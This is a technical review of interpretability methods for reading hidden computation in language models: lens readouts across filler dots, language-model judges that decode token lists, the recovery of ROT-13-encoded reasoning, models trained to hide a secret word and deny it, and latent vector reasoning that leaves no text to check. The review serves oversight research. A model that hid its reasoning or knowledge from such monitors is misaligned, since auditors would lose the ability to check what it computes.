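These rates are optimistic because Brauer and colleagues used the known answers to choose each cell. For each value, they scored several hundred cells on the same 244 examples and reported the highest score. Some of the bias comes from luck, since the highest of many noisy scores tends to be too high. Luck probably adds a few points at most, because the standard error of each rate is only about two to three points. Choosing the cell on half of the examples and scoring it on the other half would remove this part of the bias.

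The larger problem is that a person without the key wouldn't know where to look. Nothing in the model marks layer 50 at the label "Filler:" as the place for the first addend, or identifies a number found there as an addend. The best cell can also differ between versions of the same model. Most of these readings come from a copy of DeepSeek V3 compressed to 4-bit weights. In the official 8-bit version, the peaks for the first addend and the sum were in the same positions, but the second addend's peak was four positions later.

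The best-cell rates are too low in one respect. They use the same cell for every question, so an example counts as a miss if its second addend reaches the top rank one dot later. Pooling evidence from many cells avoids this, and the same researchers use pooling to decode the values without a key.

The sum's 88.5% is the least informative of the three results about hidden steps, because the sum is the answer and layer 59 is one step from the output. The lens is mostly showing a token that the model is about to print. The addends are a better test because the model never prints them.

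The two lenses peak at the same three cells and differ by at most two points. In the tests on Claude models, by contrast, the Jacobian lens did much better than the logit lens on order of operations. The results probably differ because all three best cells here are in the last fifth of the network, where the missing updates are small and the two lenses tend to agree. Comparing only the best cells therefore can't show much about the Jacobian lens, whose main advantage is in earlier layers.

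How the lens is fitted may also matter. Brauer and colleagues fitted their Jacobian lens on 100 Wikipedia passages, with the final layer as the target. In the first two-thirds of the network, this lens pushes all number tokens up together, so numbers could rank high in the whole vocabulary even if the model were not computing with them. Ranking the integers only against each other avoids this problem. The plain logit lens seems to be enough for reading single numbers from the late layers of DeepSeek V3.

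### Filler compared with written reasoning

Brauer and colleagues used the systems of equations to examine whether a model given a row of dots computes one step of the calculation at each dot. They mapped every quantity in the chain over 500 examples in each of three conditions: no filler, 25 dots, and reasoning written out in a fixed format so that each step fell at a consistent position.

With no filler, the values appear at the answer position, with the starting values in earlier layers and the answer in later ones. With dots as filler, they appear in the same layer order but are spread across the filler positions. With written reasoning, each value appears just before the position where the model writes it. The computation with dots therefore looks more like the model's ordinary single pass, spread over more positions, than like a hidden written derivation.

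In a transformer, a vector at layer 30 can use only what lower layers have computed at its own position or earlier ones. Adding filler dots gives the model more room to work in parallel, but the number of layers still limits the longest chain of steps. When the model writes down a number, that number is fed back in at the first layer, so the next step can use every layer again.

Brauer and colleagues call the comparison a visual summary of one task, and don't claim that the model runs a different algorithm in each condition. The method guarantees part of the written-reasoning map, because the logit lens shows the next token in the last few layers, so a number has to appear there just before the model writes it. Only the dots condition tests whether the lens can find a quantity that the model never prints.

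### Silent arithmetic in Claude models

In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee and colleagues use the Jacobian lens to read intermediate values without any filler. When Claude Opus 4.5 computes (4 + 17) × 2 + 7, the values 21, 42 and 49 reach the top of the lens's ranking in the order they are calculated. All three are absent from the readout for roughly the first third of the network, then rise in the ranking together and separate only at about 71% of the network's depth.

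42 and 49 are already rising in the lens's ranking before 21 reaches first place, perhaps because they are numbers of about the right size. A lenient top-K rule could therefore record all three values at nearly the same depth and miss their order, which is clear only from the depth at which each value first ranks first. Gurnee and colleagues also changed each value inside the network, and the changes worked best at about the depths where the lens had shown that value.

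The researchers traced the same calculation in more detail in Claude Sonnet 4.5. They split each residual stream vector into a few lens vectors and estimated how much each one contributed to the lens vectors in later layers. The values 21, 42 and 49 again appeared in order. The word "doubled" also appeared and contributed to 42. The model had apparently merged "times" and "2" into a single operation, and the number 2 never appeared separately. For the first addition, 17 and the result 21 appeared, but 4 did not.

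An ordinary answer key for this sum would not include "doubled", so a researcher who searches only for the numbers a person would write down can confirm that 21 and 42 are present but may miss how the model gets from one to the other. The lens readings are also incomplete, because most of the influence on the output passed through parts of the vectors that the lens could not decode.

Gurnee and colleagues also asked Sonnet 4.5 to evaluate 3² − 2 in its head while copying the sentence "The old painting hung crookedly on the wall". They read the lens at the token "ook" in "crookedly". It showed "arithmetic" and "math" in earlier layers, then "nine", then "seven", and in the last layers "edly", the next token to be copied. The logit lens also showed "nine" and then "seven", but it didn't show "arithmetic" or "math" in the earlier layers.

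They counted a trial as a success if the result ranked first at any layer and any copied token, which left many chances for a lucky hit. But with no instruction about the calculation, the success rate was about zero, so luck can't explain much of the effect. It is less clear how much the instruction to concentrate matters, since mentioning the target in the prompt worked nearly as well.

The result doesn't appear at every token. When the model had to think about citrus fruits while doing the sum, the fruit words appeared at "ook" and the result of the sum at "on", so reading the lens only at "ook" would have missed the sum. Across trials, when one of the two was in the top ten at a token, the other was too only 9% of the time, compared with 29% in a shuffled control. The result of the sum still reached the top five at some token in 72% of trials, down from 95% when the sum was the only task.

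In another test, Sonnet 4.5 had to silently count the characters in each line of a passage. At the end of a 40-character line, earlier layers gave words such as "lines" and "length". Middle layers gave "forty", along with 39, 41, 43, "fifty" and "thirty".

These near misses have at least two possible causes, which would produce the same list. The model's own count may be approximate, or the count may be exact but the readout imprecise, because the vectors for neighbouring numbers are similar. In a related test on eleven passages, the model gave the right count on nearly every trial when the question required it, which suggests that the readout causes at least some of the imprecision.

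Accuracy also depended heavily on the prompt's wording. Gurnee and colleagues measured how often the top-ranked number matched the true line width. In Opus 4.5, this share ranged from 14% to 56% across different ways of asking for the same count. Some phrasings were direct ("count the characters") and others were less direct, so some may not have led the model to count. A success rate for silent counting is therefore hard to interpret without knowing the prompt.

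The task also affects whether a number appears, as in the earlier line-break example. Number tokens appeared at more positions when the model was asked for the first letter of the count than when it was asked for the count itself. Asked for the first letter for a line of 46 characters, it answered "F" and printed no number. The number seems to become readable when the model has to use it in a further step, whether or not the model prints it.

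### Values that later layers cover up

Most of the readings so far come from very large models. Three logit-lens studies from 2026 looked at smaller models, some of which failed at their tasks, and found intermediate values that are readable at one depth but hard to find at the next.

In *Disentangling Mathematical Reasoning in LLMs*, Baeumel, van Genabith and Ostermann (2026) studied simple sums in GPT-NeoX-20B, an open model from 2022. Each set had 500 prompts of the form "Please calculate 306 + 136 =", with every number small enough to be a single token. They applied the lens twice in each layer, once after attention and once after the feed-forward part.

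The results depended heavily on where in the layer the lens was applied. The first operand was the top token after the attention part of some layer in 49% of questions, and the second in 45%, on average around layer 21 of 44. After the feed-forward part, neither operand appeared among the top predictions in any layer, so a lens applied only at the end of each layer would have missed both. The feed-forward part could have hidden an operand without erasing it, by pushing other tokens above it in the ranking, as when "93" overtook "5" in the toy example.

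When all the numbers were below 100, the right answer first appeared as early as layer 26 and became the top token around layers 32 to 34. For larger numbers, it appeared only around layers 35 to 40 and rose sharply in the last layer. The plus sign appeared at about the same depth and was the top token after attention at layer 37 in nearly every question.

In 64% of questions, only one of the two operands ever reached the top. Baeumel and colleagues suggest that the other is present in a form the lens cannot decode, and that the model transforms it step by step into the result. To test this, they gave the model sums with three operands, such as 75 + 16 − 48. If one operand can stay hidden, the model should succeed when the lens shows the other two. The model got at most 12% correct, and in 62% of cases the lens had shown one operand or none.

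This is weak evidence for their account, though they read it as support. At least 88% of the answers were wrong, so at least 26% of the questions failed even though two or more operands had reached the top. Missing operators may explain some of these failures, since the lens did not show both the plus and the minus sign in the mixed sums. With so few right answers, it is also hard to tell whether correct answers are more common when the operands are visible.

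Datta, Marreddy and colleagues (2026), in *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression*, asked a dozen Llama, Qwen and Gemma models of 2 to 9 billion parameters how many times a letter occurs in a word. The 10,000 prompts were split equally among the answers 1, 2 and 3, and the models did about as well as random guessing (33%). Qwen and Gemma models mostly answered "1" regardless of the word, while Llama models spread their answers almost evenly.

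Probes could nevertheless predict the correct count from early and middle layers. To find out where it got lost, Datta and colleagues used the logit lens to follow the gap between two probabilities through the network:

gap = P(the model's final answer) − P(the correct answer)

Suppose the correct count is 2 but the model outputs "1". The gap is the probability the lens assigns to "1" minus the probability it assigns to "2". If these are 0.3 and 0.5 at a middle layer, the gap is −0.2, and the correct answer is ahead. If they are 0.6 and 0.2 at the last layer, the gap is 0.4. The layers where the gap rises are the ones that shifted the prediction from "2" to "1". Datta and colleagues trace the suppression of the correct answer mostly to the feed-forward parts of the last two layers, and sometimes to attention heads in the final layer.

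They conclude that the models often compute the right count and then suppress it. The late reversal is decent evidence that the last layers favour a default answer, but weaker evidence that the model had finished counting. With only three possible answers, the right one will lead by chance about a third of the time in any one layer, and more often if a researcher looks at several layers. A hidden value such as 79 in a system of equations is much less likely to lead by chance.

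Curth and colleagues tested models of up to 14 billion parameters on stories with chains of two to ten family relations, using 100 stories for each length. In all models, relation words became readable about two-thirds of the way through the network. In some of the larger ones, the right answer began to rise several layers earlier for short chains than for long ones. In almost every model, the relation words then lost some probability in the final layers, which can also make a right answer disappear.

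The drop was largest in Phi-4-Reasoning. On ten-step stories, the lens found the right relation in up to 50% of cases in the middle of the network, but in only 10% at the last layer, where the top token was often a blank to fill in. Curth and colleagues think this may be partly because the model's later training used a chat format and their prompts didn't. The drop looks the same on a graph as the suppressed letter counts, but a different prompt might be enough to fix it.

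These readings concern the final relation, so they don't show whether the model works out the relations in between. In one five-step story, Kenneth's wife has a son, who has a son called Jim. Jim has a brother, Adrian, who has a brother called Juan. The model must say how Juan is related to Kenneth, and the answer is "grandson". But Jim and Adrian are also Kenneth's grandsons, so "grandson" in a middle layer could be the final answer or an intermediate result. To tell them apart, a researcher would need stories in which the relation changes at every step.

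## Language-model judges that label token lists without an answer key

Brauer and colleagues had to know the hidden values before they could draw their heatmaps. Someone checking a model on an unfamiliar question has no answer key and must work from hundreds of ranked token lists, most of them full of punctuation and word fragments.

The same researchers built a pipeline for interpreting token lists without an answer key. It condenses all the lists for one question into a single list of 50 tokens. A second language model, the judge, reads that list and guesses the hidden values. The pipeline needs no training or labels, and the researchers use an answer key only to score the guesses.

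### From internal vectors to fifty tokens

The pipeline saves the residual stream vector at every layer and filler position, then applies the logit lens in layers 30 to 60, the half of the network where the lens is more reliable. Brauer and colleagues count 53 filler positions in DeepSeek V3 when the filler is 50 dots, which makes about 1,600 layer-position pairs to combine.

Some tokens rank high whatever the question is, usually because they belong to the format of the prompt. To push these down, the pipeline compares each example with the rest of its batch. For every cell and every token v, it calculates

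score(v) = P(v) in this example − average P(v) over all examples

Suppose that at one cell "Answer" has a probability of 0.40 in this example and 0.39 on average, while "93" has 0.05 here and 0.01 on average. The raw lens ranks "Answer" far above "93". Subtracting each token's average gives "Answer" a score of 0.01 and "93" a score of 0.04.

The pipeline keeps the 30 best tokens in each cell, adds up each token's scores over all the cells, and passes the 50 tokens with the highest totals to the judge. A token can get onto the list by being very probable in a few cells or slightly more probable than usual in many. Pooling catches values that appear one dot late, but the list doesn't show which cells a token came from, so the judge can't see the order visible in the heatmaps.

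The judge is Claude Haiku 4.5 or the stronger Claude Sonnet 4.6. It receives the 50 tokens with their scores and returns a main guess and up to ten alternatives. Brauer and colleagues withheld the question and the model's answer because these would make the job too easy. For example, a judge given "the atomic number of tungsten plus the atomic number of carbon" could work out 74 and 6 without using the tokens.

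### Reading one list

One of the lists they gave to the judge begins like this:

| Rank | Token | Score | Probable meaning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 硼 | 37.3 | Chinese for boron, element 5 |
| 2 | "Neptune" | 13.5 | Neptunium, element 93 |
| 3 | "filler" | 9.0 | Format of the prompt |
| 4 | "93" | 8.7 | Neptunium's number |
| 5 | 五号 | 7.0 | Chinese for "number five" |
| 6 | "5" | 6.1 | Boron's number |
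| 7 | "Np" | 4.8 | Neptunium's symbol |
| 8 | " Californ" | 4.4 | Californium, element 98 |
| 9 | "uranium" | 4.0 | Element 92, next to neptunium |
| 10 | " ." | 3.7 | The filler itself |

The meanings in the last column are inferred from the tokens. If they are right, the question asked for the sum of the atomic numbers of boron and neptunium, which is 5 + 93 = 98. The fragment "Californ" probably comes from californium, since californium is element 98 and nothing else on the list suggests the US state. The model may be representing the sum partly as the element with that atomic number.

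Each cell adds at most 1 to a token's total, so boron's 37.3 must come from at least 38 cells. The token "filler" still ranks third, so the subtraction doesn't remove all of the formatting.

This list would pass the direct test for two facts, because its two highest-ranked numbers are 93 and 5. If "5" ranked below two other numbers, the direct test would fail, but a judge could still pick it out because boron at the top of the list makes it the obvious choice. A judge that knows the periodic table could also answer 5 if the number were not on the list at all. These two ways of reaching the right answer imply very different things about the model under study, and they are hard to tell apart in the results.

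### How often the guesses are right

The figures below show how often the top two candidates included the true value, or both values for two-fact addition. They cover only questions the model answered correctly and pool six to nine filler conditions.

| Task | Model | Examples | Direct match | Haiku | Sonnet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-fact addition | DeepSeek V3 | 3,239 | 84.8% | 89.3% | 94.3% |
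| Two-fact addition | DeepSeek V3 | 1,460 | 35.2% | 51.1% | 82.3% |
| Two-fact addition | Kimi K2 | 2,082 | 74.1% | 75.7% | 90.0% |
| Letter position (names) | DeepSeek V3 | 2,702 | 66.9% | 85.9% | 92.7% |
| Letter position (names) | Kimi K2 | 2,997 | 62.4% | 83.9% | 90.2% |
| System of equations | DeepSeek V3 | 1,824 | 82.1% | 82.6% | 82.6% |

The headline recovery rate of 82–94% comes from the Sonnet column, which allows two guesses even when there is one value to find. With a single guess on one-fact addition, direct matching falls to 63.4% and Sonnet to 83.7%. On the equations, the middle variable is the top number in only 55% of lists.

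On two-fact addition in DeepSeek V3, the hardest task, Sonnet scores 31 points higher than Haiku on the same lists, so this kind of recovery rate partly measures the judge. The gap is smaller in Kimi K2, where the addends are more often the top two tokens and a judge has less to correct. In Kimi K2.5, the reasoning-trained successor, both addends are in the top two in 80.6% of examples, measured without a judge.

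Brauer and colleagues report a variation of at most five points between filler conditions. This is roughly true of Sonnet's scores, but direct matching on one-fact addition ranges from 76.3% with 100 dots to 93.2% with 25 counting tokens. Long rows of dots seem to push the fact down only a place or two. It ranks first in 40.6% of lists with 100 dots and 66.0% with ten, but it is in the top three about 90% of the time in both cases.

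The pipeline gave similar results on the 4-bit and 8-bit versions of DeepSeek V3. On two-fact addition with ten dots, direct top-2 recovery was 34.0% for the 4-bit version and 28.6% for the 8-bit version, while Sonnet's recovery was 82.4% and 86.6%, respectively.

City names are harder than element names. With ten dots in DeepSeek V3, Sonnet found 96.2% of the elements and 86.2% of the capitals.

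### What the judge adds

A judge might score well by guessing numbers that are common in this sort of question. To test this, Brauer and colleagues gave the judge the token list from a different question and scored its output against the original answer. Recovery fell to around 1%, and to zero or nearly zero on two-fact addition. The judge's accuracy therefore depends on the particular list it is given.

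That leaves open what the judge does with the list. It may be picking out numbers that are there, or it may be working out numbers that aren't. Two further controls, run with Sonnet on two-fact addition, bear on this:

| What Sonnet received | DeepSeek V3 | Kimi K2 |
|---|---|---|
| The full list | 82.3% | 90.0% |
| The numbers only | 36.4% | 73.1% |
| The full list, with the true addends replaced by random numbers | 39.2% | 28.2% |
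| (Direct match, no judge) | 35.2% | 74.1% |

Sonnet does no better than direct matching without the words in the token lists, so its whole advantage comes from tokens like 硼 and "Np". The words are not enough on their own, since Sonnet loses 43 points for DeepSeek V3 and 62 for Kimi K2 when the true addends are removed. Brauer and colleagues conclude that the judge selects among numbers supplied by the studied model's internal vectors rather than generating them itself.

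The last control supports a less clear conclusion. Sonnet named both addends exactly in 39.2% of the DeepSeek V3 examples after the researchers had removed both from the list, which is more often than direct matching finds both on the intact list. Sonnet is very unlikely to have done this by luck. It most likely read the names of two elements and recalled their atomic numbers.

The figure may also understate or overstate what Sonnet can infer. It may be too low because the random replacements put wrong numbers in prominent places. A judge given boron next to "47" may rely on the 47, so leaving those places blank might have produced a higher rate. It may be too high because the sum stays on the list if it was already there, and subtracting boron's atomic number, 5, from 98 gives 93. Tokens like 五号 would also survive if the replacement covered only digits.

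The published counts give a rough idea of how much inference the full-list scores require. In DeepSeek V3, 946 of the 1,460 lists (64.8%) fail the direct top-2 test. Of those 946, 92.5% contain the first addend somewhere among their numbers and 77.0% contain the second, so between 80% and 85% of all the lists must contain both. Sonnet's 82.3% with two guesses falls inside that range, so in principle it could come entirely from selecting well among the listed numbers. With ten guesses, however, Sonnet names both addends in 95.5% of examples, so in at least a tenth of examples it must have named a number that was not on the list.

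The judge probably both selects answers from the token list and infers them, but selects more than it infers. Inference is a problem on two-fact addition because most of the words on the list aren't products of hidden computation. The question names boron and neptunium, so a model could keep "boron" active over the dots without ever retrieving the number 5, and Sonnet could still infer 5 from the list. Withholding the question from the judge doesn't prevent this, because the token list reveals much of the question. The same problem applies to one-fact addition, where Sonnet could infer 35 from a token like "Mozart", and to capitals, where it could infer Chandigarh from "Haryana". Brauer and colleagues describe the judge's rates as assisted by context, though the summary of their results presents those rates first.

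The equations avoid the problem because their variables have nonsense names and their numbers are random, so no word on the list can hint at 79. On the equations, the judges score half a point higher than direct matching. The equations and the direct-match column are the better evidence that a model holds a particular number. The Sonnet column is a fair estimate of how well an auditor could reconstruct the whole problem from the model's internal vectors, which may be what the auditor wants.

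### What the auditor has to know in advance

Brauer and colleagues call their standard judge prompt neutral, and it doesn't mention chemistry or geography. But for two-fact addition, they ask the judge which two numbers the model was thinking about. They also tell the judge that the model was doing a calculation, that words such as "Filler" and "Answer" are irrelevant, and that Chinese tokens may appear. An auditor looking at an unexplained row of dots wouldn't know whether there were two hidden numbers, five or none. The researchers didn't test a judge that had to decide how many values to report.

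A more specific prompt helps when the judge still makes mistakes. Telling the judge that the hidden thing is a city raises top-2 recovery on Kimi K2's capitals with ten dots from 78.9% to 90.0% for Sonnet and from 74.3% to 87.7% for Haiku. Sonnet's first-guess recovery rises even more, from 62.1% to 84.3%. Presumably, when the list contains both a state and its capital, the judge can't tell which to report unless the prompt specifies a city. On element names, Sonnet was already near its ceiling and gained almost nothing. When the judge is given another question's list, recovery stays at about 1% even with the specific prompt, so the gain doesn't come from the hint making cities easier to guess.

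Subtracting averages also requires the auditor to have a batch of comparable prompts. Each average is specific to a layer and a position, so the prompts must have the same layout and the same length of filler. Their hidden values must also vary. If every question were about boron, subtracting the average would remove the signal for boron. An auditor with only one suspicious transcript would have to write variants of it to use this method.

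Judges can also work from token lists made without subtracting the average. When Brauer and colleagues ranked tokens by raw probability, Sonnet's top-2 recovery on two-fact addition with ten dots fell from 82.4% to 73.8%, but on names it hardly changed. With counting tokens as filler, Haiku did better on the raw lists, finding both addends in ten guesses 90.6% of the time, against 79.1% with subtraction. The researchers' explanation is that counting puts digits into the average for every example, so subtracting it also suppresses numbers that are real hidden values. This can't be the full explanation, because Sonnet did better with subtraction on the same counting examples (78.3% against 68.1% in two guesses).

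### Misses

When the pipeline misses a value, it usually returns another number from the same problem. On one-fact addition, the top-ranked number is most often the addend printed in the question (39–69% of misses, depending on the filler) or the sum (16–29%). On two-fact addition with 25 dots, when neither addend is in the top two, the top two include the exact sum 41% of the time and a number within five of it 73% of the time.

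Brauer and colleagues also report that 98.4% of failed two-fact lists in DeepSeek V3 include the sum or a number within one of an addend among their top numbers, compared with 11% by chance. This test is easy to pass because the first addend alone is enough, and most failed lists contain it. The second addend's rank is more useful. When the second addend appears on a failed list, its median rank is 3, just outside the cutoff.

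The equations are the most informative because each question has a chain of five known quantities. The table uses the earlier example with "bec" and "cad".

| Quantity | In the example | Ranked first | In the top five |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting value (given) | 50 | 0% | 22% |
| Its multiple | 100 | 3% | 42% |
| Middle variable | 79 | 55% | 95% |
| Its multiple | 158 | 30% | 86% |
| Answer | 129 | 6% | 65% |

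When the middle variable isn't in first place, the next value in the chain is there 67% of the time and the answer 14% of the time. Only 5% of these misses are numbers with no connection to the problem. The starting value is the only one of the five that appears in the prompt, and it ranks lowest, so these lists aren't simply repeating numbers the model has read. (One-fact addition is different, since there the printed addend is the most common intruder.)

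The list contains most of the computation, but its numbers are unlabelled. An auditor who takes the top number to be the value of "cad" is wrong 45% of the time, even though the right number is nearly always in the top five.

### Wrong answers

A readout that works only when the model succeeds would be of limited use for finding out why it fails. The pipeline runs in the same way on wrong answers, and with ten dots the direct top-2 results were as follows:

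| What the top two contain | Model | Right answers | Wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both addends | DeepSeek V3 | 34.0% | 55.4% |
| The sum | DeepSeek V3 | 21.7% | 2.0% |
| Both addends | Kimi K2 | 72.4% | 81.8% |
| The sum | Kimi K2 | 11.2% | 0.7% |
| The fact, one-fact addition | DeepSeek V3 | 80.6% | 72.0% |
| The capital | DeepSeek V3 | 58.3% | 47.9% |
| The capital | Kimi K2 | 57.5% | 41.6% |

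On two-fact addition, the addends are easier to find when the model gets the sum wrong. Brauer and colleagues attribute this to competition, because a sum in the top two leaves room for only one addend. The sizes of the changes fit this explanation well. In DeepSeek V3, the sum's share is 19.7 points lower when the answer is wrong, and the addends' share is 21.4 points higher. In Kimi K2, the figures are 10.5 and 9.4. The addends therefore needn't be any stronger in the wrong answers to be easier to find.

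They interpret this as the model retrieving both facts but failing to add them. The evidence for retrieval is good, since Sonnet recovers both addends in 83.6% of the two-fact questions that DeepSeek V3 got wrong. This also answers a concern about the main results, which left out those questions, three-quarters of the two-fact set. The evidence about the addition is weaker. The test checks only for the correct sum, so a model that added 5 and 93 and got 97 would look the same as one that never computed a sum. The questions were also grouped by whether the model printed the correct sum, so we should expect some gap between the groups close to the output.

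For questions about capitals, the correct city appears on the token list less often when the model's answer is wrong than when it is right. This suggests that in some of the wrong cases the model never retrieved the city.

### Rebuilding reasoning written in a cipher

Fang and Marks (2025), in *Unsupervised decoding of encoded reasoning using language model interpretability*, had already combined the logit lens with a language model to recover whole passages. They studied a model that reasons in ROT-13, a cipher that moves each letter 13 places along the alphabet, so that "Paris" becomes "Cnevf". The model does write its values down, but a reader who doesn't know the cipher can't recognize them.

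None of the open models the researchers tried reasoned in ROT-13 when asked, so they trained one to do it. They collected DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B's English reasoning on a large set of user prompts, converted it to ROT-13, and fine-tuned the same model on about 85,500 of the resulting examples. They then wrote 50 questions asking for the capital of the state where a famous person was born or died. The fine-tuned model answered 72% correctly. Its decoded reasoning named the right person in 73.5% of cases and the right state in 83.7%, allowing for small spelling errors.

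While the model was writing a word of its reasoning, the logit lens was most likely to show that word's English translation around layer 58 of 80. The model evidently had the English word by that depth and turned it into cipher text afterwards.

To get readable passages, they took the lens's top token at each position, removed repeated words, and asked a small model, Llama-8B, to reconstruct the result as a "corrupted" transcript. A larger model, Llama-70B, then rated the reconstruction's similarity to the true English text from 0 to 10. Reconstructions from layer 58 scored much higher than those from layer 40. Averaging over layers 54 to 62 helped very little, but discarding the tokens the lens was least confident about helped substantially.

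The small model's mistakes show how a language model can add unsupported details when it fills in gaps. On a question about the US secretary of state in 2009, the lens transcript contained the fragment "Cond" several times, along with "Obama" and "Hillary Clinton". The reconstruction has Condoleezza Rice serving under George W. Bush, who does not appear in the transcript, and then gives Hillary Clinton's birthplace. On a question about Sally Ride, it adds that Ride was born in 1951. The year is correct but appears in neither the transcript nor the model's own reasoning. The reconstruction also gives Ride's birthplace as Sacramento, where the original has only California.

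The year is the more troubling of these errors, because a reader who checked it would find it correct and might wrongly conclude that the model under study had computed it. Supplying the year takes the same kind of inference as turning "boron" into 5, but a free-form paragraph has no numbers-only control to reveal it.

The lens may be correct in showing "Cond". Rice held the office until January 2009, so the model could well have represented her name internally before writing Clinton's. A grader that compares the reconstruction with the written reasoning counts anything the model represented but didn't write as a mistake.

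Fang and Marks point out that their training method may have made the problem easy. They lightly fine-tuned the model on translations of its own English reasoning, so it could keep reasoning in English and learn to encipher at the end. A model that developed a private notation through reinforcement learning might have no English words in its middle layers.

### Labels for secrets and directions

In *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*, Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025) trained models to hold information and deny having it. One of these models gives hints about a secret word, such as "gold", but never outputs it. A small auditor model, Gemma 3 4B, receives the top logit lens tokens from a middle layer and gets one guess at the word. As in the filler study, the researchers tell the auditor what sort of thing to look for.

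The lens raised the auditor's success rate over simple baselines in all three settings, but a cruder method did better. The researchers started the model's reply with words like "My secret is:" and let it continue, which often led the model to reveal its secret and required no access to its internal vectors. Brauer and colleagues' tasks have no equivalent comparison, so it isn't known whether a similar prompt would get a model to report the numbers it had used over the dots.

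For the same secret-word game, *Towards eliciting latent knowledge from LLMs with mechanistic interpretability* (2025) uses no judge. It averages the logit lens probabilities at layer 32 over the positions of the model's response, removes every token the model wrote, and takes the remaining tokens with the highest averages as its guesses. A similar removal step would be useful for the filler lists. Removing only the question's words from them would show directly how much of Sonnet's advantage comes from reading those words.

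Gur-Arieh, Mayan and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions*, label features instead of cells. A feature is a direction, a fixed pattern in a model's vectors that is active on some inputs and not others. The researchers project each feature through the output matrix, give GPT-4o mini the 50 highest-scoring and 50 lowest-scoring tokens, and ask for a description. The label is meant to apply wherever the feature is active, whereas the filler pipeline produces a new reading for each question.

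Because features have no answer key, the descriptions were tested by prediction. In one test, a judge saw three sets of texts, one written by the model with the feature amplified and two with random features amplified instead, and picked the set that fitted the description. A random choice would be right a third of the time. For features from the residual stream of Gemma-2 2B, descriptions from projected tokens passed 56.5% of the time, against 49.2% for the usual method, which bases descriptions on the inputs that activate the feature. In the other test, a language model used the description to write sentences that should or shouldn't activate the feature, and the usual method did better. On individual neurons in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, it passed 85.6% of the time, against 71.2% for projected tokens.

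The descriptions are much less precise than a number. One generated from projected tokens reads, in part, "Concepts related to time measurement such as days, weeks, weekends, and months". Gur-Arieh and colleagues compared 100 pairs of descriptions that had passed both tests and found no clear relation between the two descriptions in 13% of the pairs. They also found that the method was sensitive to the prompt's wording, as Brauer and colleagues did with city names.

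### How far to trust a judge's score

In the filler study, the judge proposes a value and a fixed rule compares it with the answer key, so a lenient judge can't inflate the result. When a language model does the grading, as in the cipher study, its errors directly affect the score.

The usual check is to have people mark a sample and calculate Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond what chance would give:

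κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Krojer, Nayak and colleagues (2026) report in *LatentLens* that GPT-5 reached κ = 0.68 on 1,020 cases. Two markers would get this value if they agreed 84% of the time and would agree 50% of the time by chance, since κ = (0.84 − 0.5) / (1 − 0.5) = 0.68. The judge is given a patch of an image and five words decoded from a vision-language model's vector for that patch, and decides whether any of the words fits. Their method retrieves whole sentences, but they gave the judge single words because the sentences distracted it and made its verdicts inconsistent. Extra context helped Sonnet with the element lists, so whether a judge should see more evidently depends on the task.

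Agreement also depends on what the judge has to assess. *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?* (2026) reports a kappa between people and model judges of 0.86 on task accuracy and 0.75 on the quality of descriptions. Kappa drops to 0.48 on whether a plan for validating an explanation is sound, and the human markers also agreed less with each other on that. As a precaution, the study uses two judges and keeps the lower score.

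Language-model judges also tend to give higher scores than people do. In *Representation as a Bottleneck for Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026), people gave the output of one interpretability system an average of 4.01, while GPT-5.1 gave it 4.25 and Claude Opus gave it 4.60. On faithfulness, Claude Opus's score was 0.71 points above the human average, and GPT-5.1's was slightly below it. However, the judges ranked the qualities in much the same order as people did. If Llama-70B behaves similarly, the cipher study's finding that layer 58 scores higher than layer 40 is more reliable than any particular score out of ten.

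## Models trained to reason in vectors instead of text

A latent reasoning model is trained to pass vectors instead of words from one reasoning step to the next. It writes no text between the question and the answer, unlike the model in the cipher study, which wrote out its reasoning in a form few people could read. This leaves a supervisor with no text to check, but the reasoning passes through a few known positions, so researchers know where to look for it.

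### How Coconut and CODI work

When an ordinary model writes out its reasoning, it reduces each final-layer vector to a single token and uses that token as the input for the next position. *The Weight of Silence* (2026) points out that this discards anything else the vector represented, such as a second plausible next step.

Coconut, which Hao and colleagues introduced in 2024, leaves out the token. The final-layer vector at one position becomes the input at the next:

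input at position k = final-layer vector at position k − 1

Chang, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *Unlocking the Black Box of Latent Reasoning*, explain why a model can use its own final-layer vector as input. Some models, including GPT-2, use the same matrix to look up input tokens and to score output tokens. In these models, writing a token and reading it back is roughly the same as replacing the final-layer vector with the nearest token's vector. If the two vectors are already close, skipping the replacement changes little. That closeness would also be a reason to expect the logit lens to work on these final-layer vectors.

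CODI, a 2025 method from Shen and colleagues, runs the same loop but sends each vector through a small two-layer network before feeding it back. In both methods, one special marker starts the latent reasoning and another ends it after a fixed number of vectors, usually six. The model then answers in text.

Coconut and CODI both train models on written solutions. For example, if Carmen needs 10 minutes per crossword and 5 per sudoku, the written solution for the time she needs to solve 3 crosswords and 8 sudokus is 10 × 3 = 30, 5 × 8 = 40, 30 + 40 = 70. Coconut starts with a model that writes all three equations. Training then replaces the first equation with vectors, then the first two, then all three. CODI trains one model to solve each problem both in writing and in vectors, and pushes the model's internal states just before the answer to match. Neither method specifies what any particular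 vector should contain.

### Do the answers depend on the vectors?

A value read from a reasoning vector explains little if the model would give the same answer without that vector. In *Are Latent Reasoning Models Easily Interpretable?*, Dilgren and Wiegreffe (2026) therefore tested whether models needed their reasoning vectors before decoding any. They trained Coconut and CODI versions of two small models, GPT-2 small and Llama-3.2-1B, on three datasets. GSM8k-Aug contains school arithmetic problems. PrOntoQA and ProsQA contain logic puzzles about invented categories that require combining facts such as "every bompus is a wumpus".

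They inserted the end marker early, after zero to five vectors, and compared the model's answer with its answer after all six. The table gives the average share of the reasoning the model needed before its answer stopped changing. For models that reason in writing, they removed whole steps instead.

| Base model | Dataset | Written reasoning | Coconut | CODI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | GSM8k-Aug | 99% | 69% | 54% |
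| GPT-2 small | ProsQA | 98% | 0% | 4% |
| GPT-2 small | PrOntoQA | 47% | under 1% | under 1% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | GSM8k-Aug | 91% | 23% | 38% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | ProsQA | 75% | under 1% | under 1% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | PrOntoQA | 55% | under 1% | under 1% |

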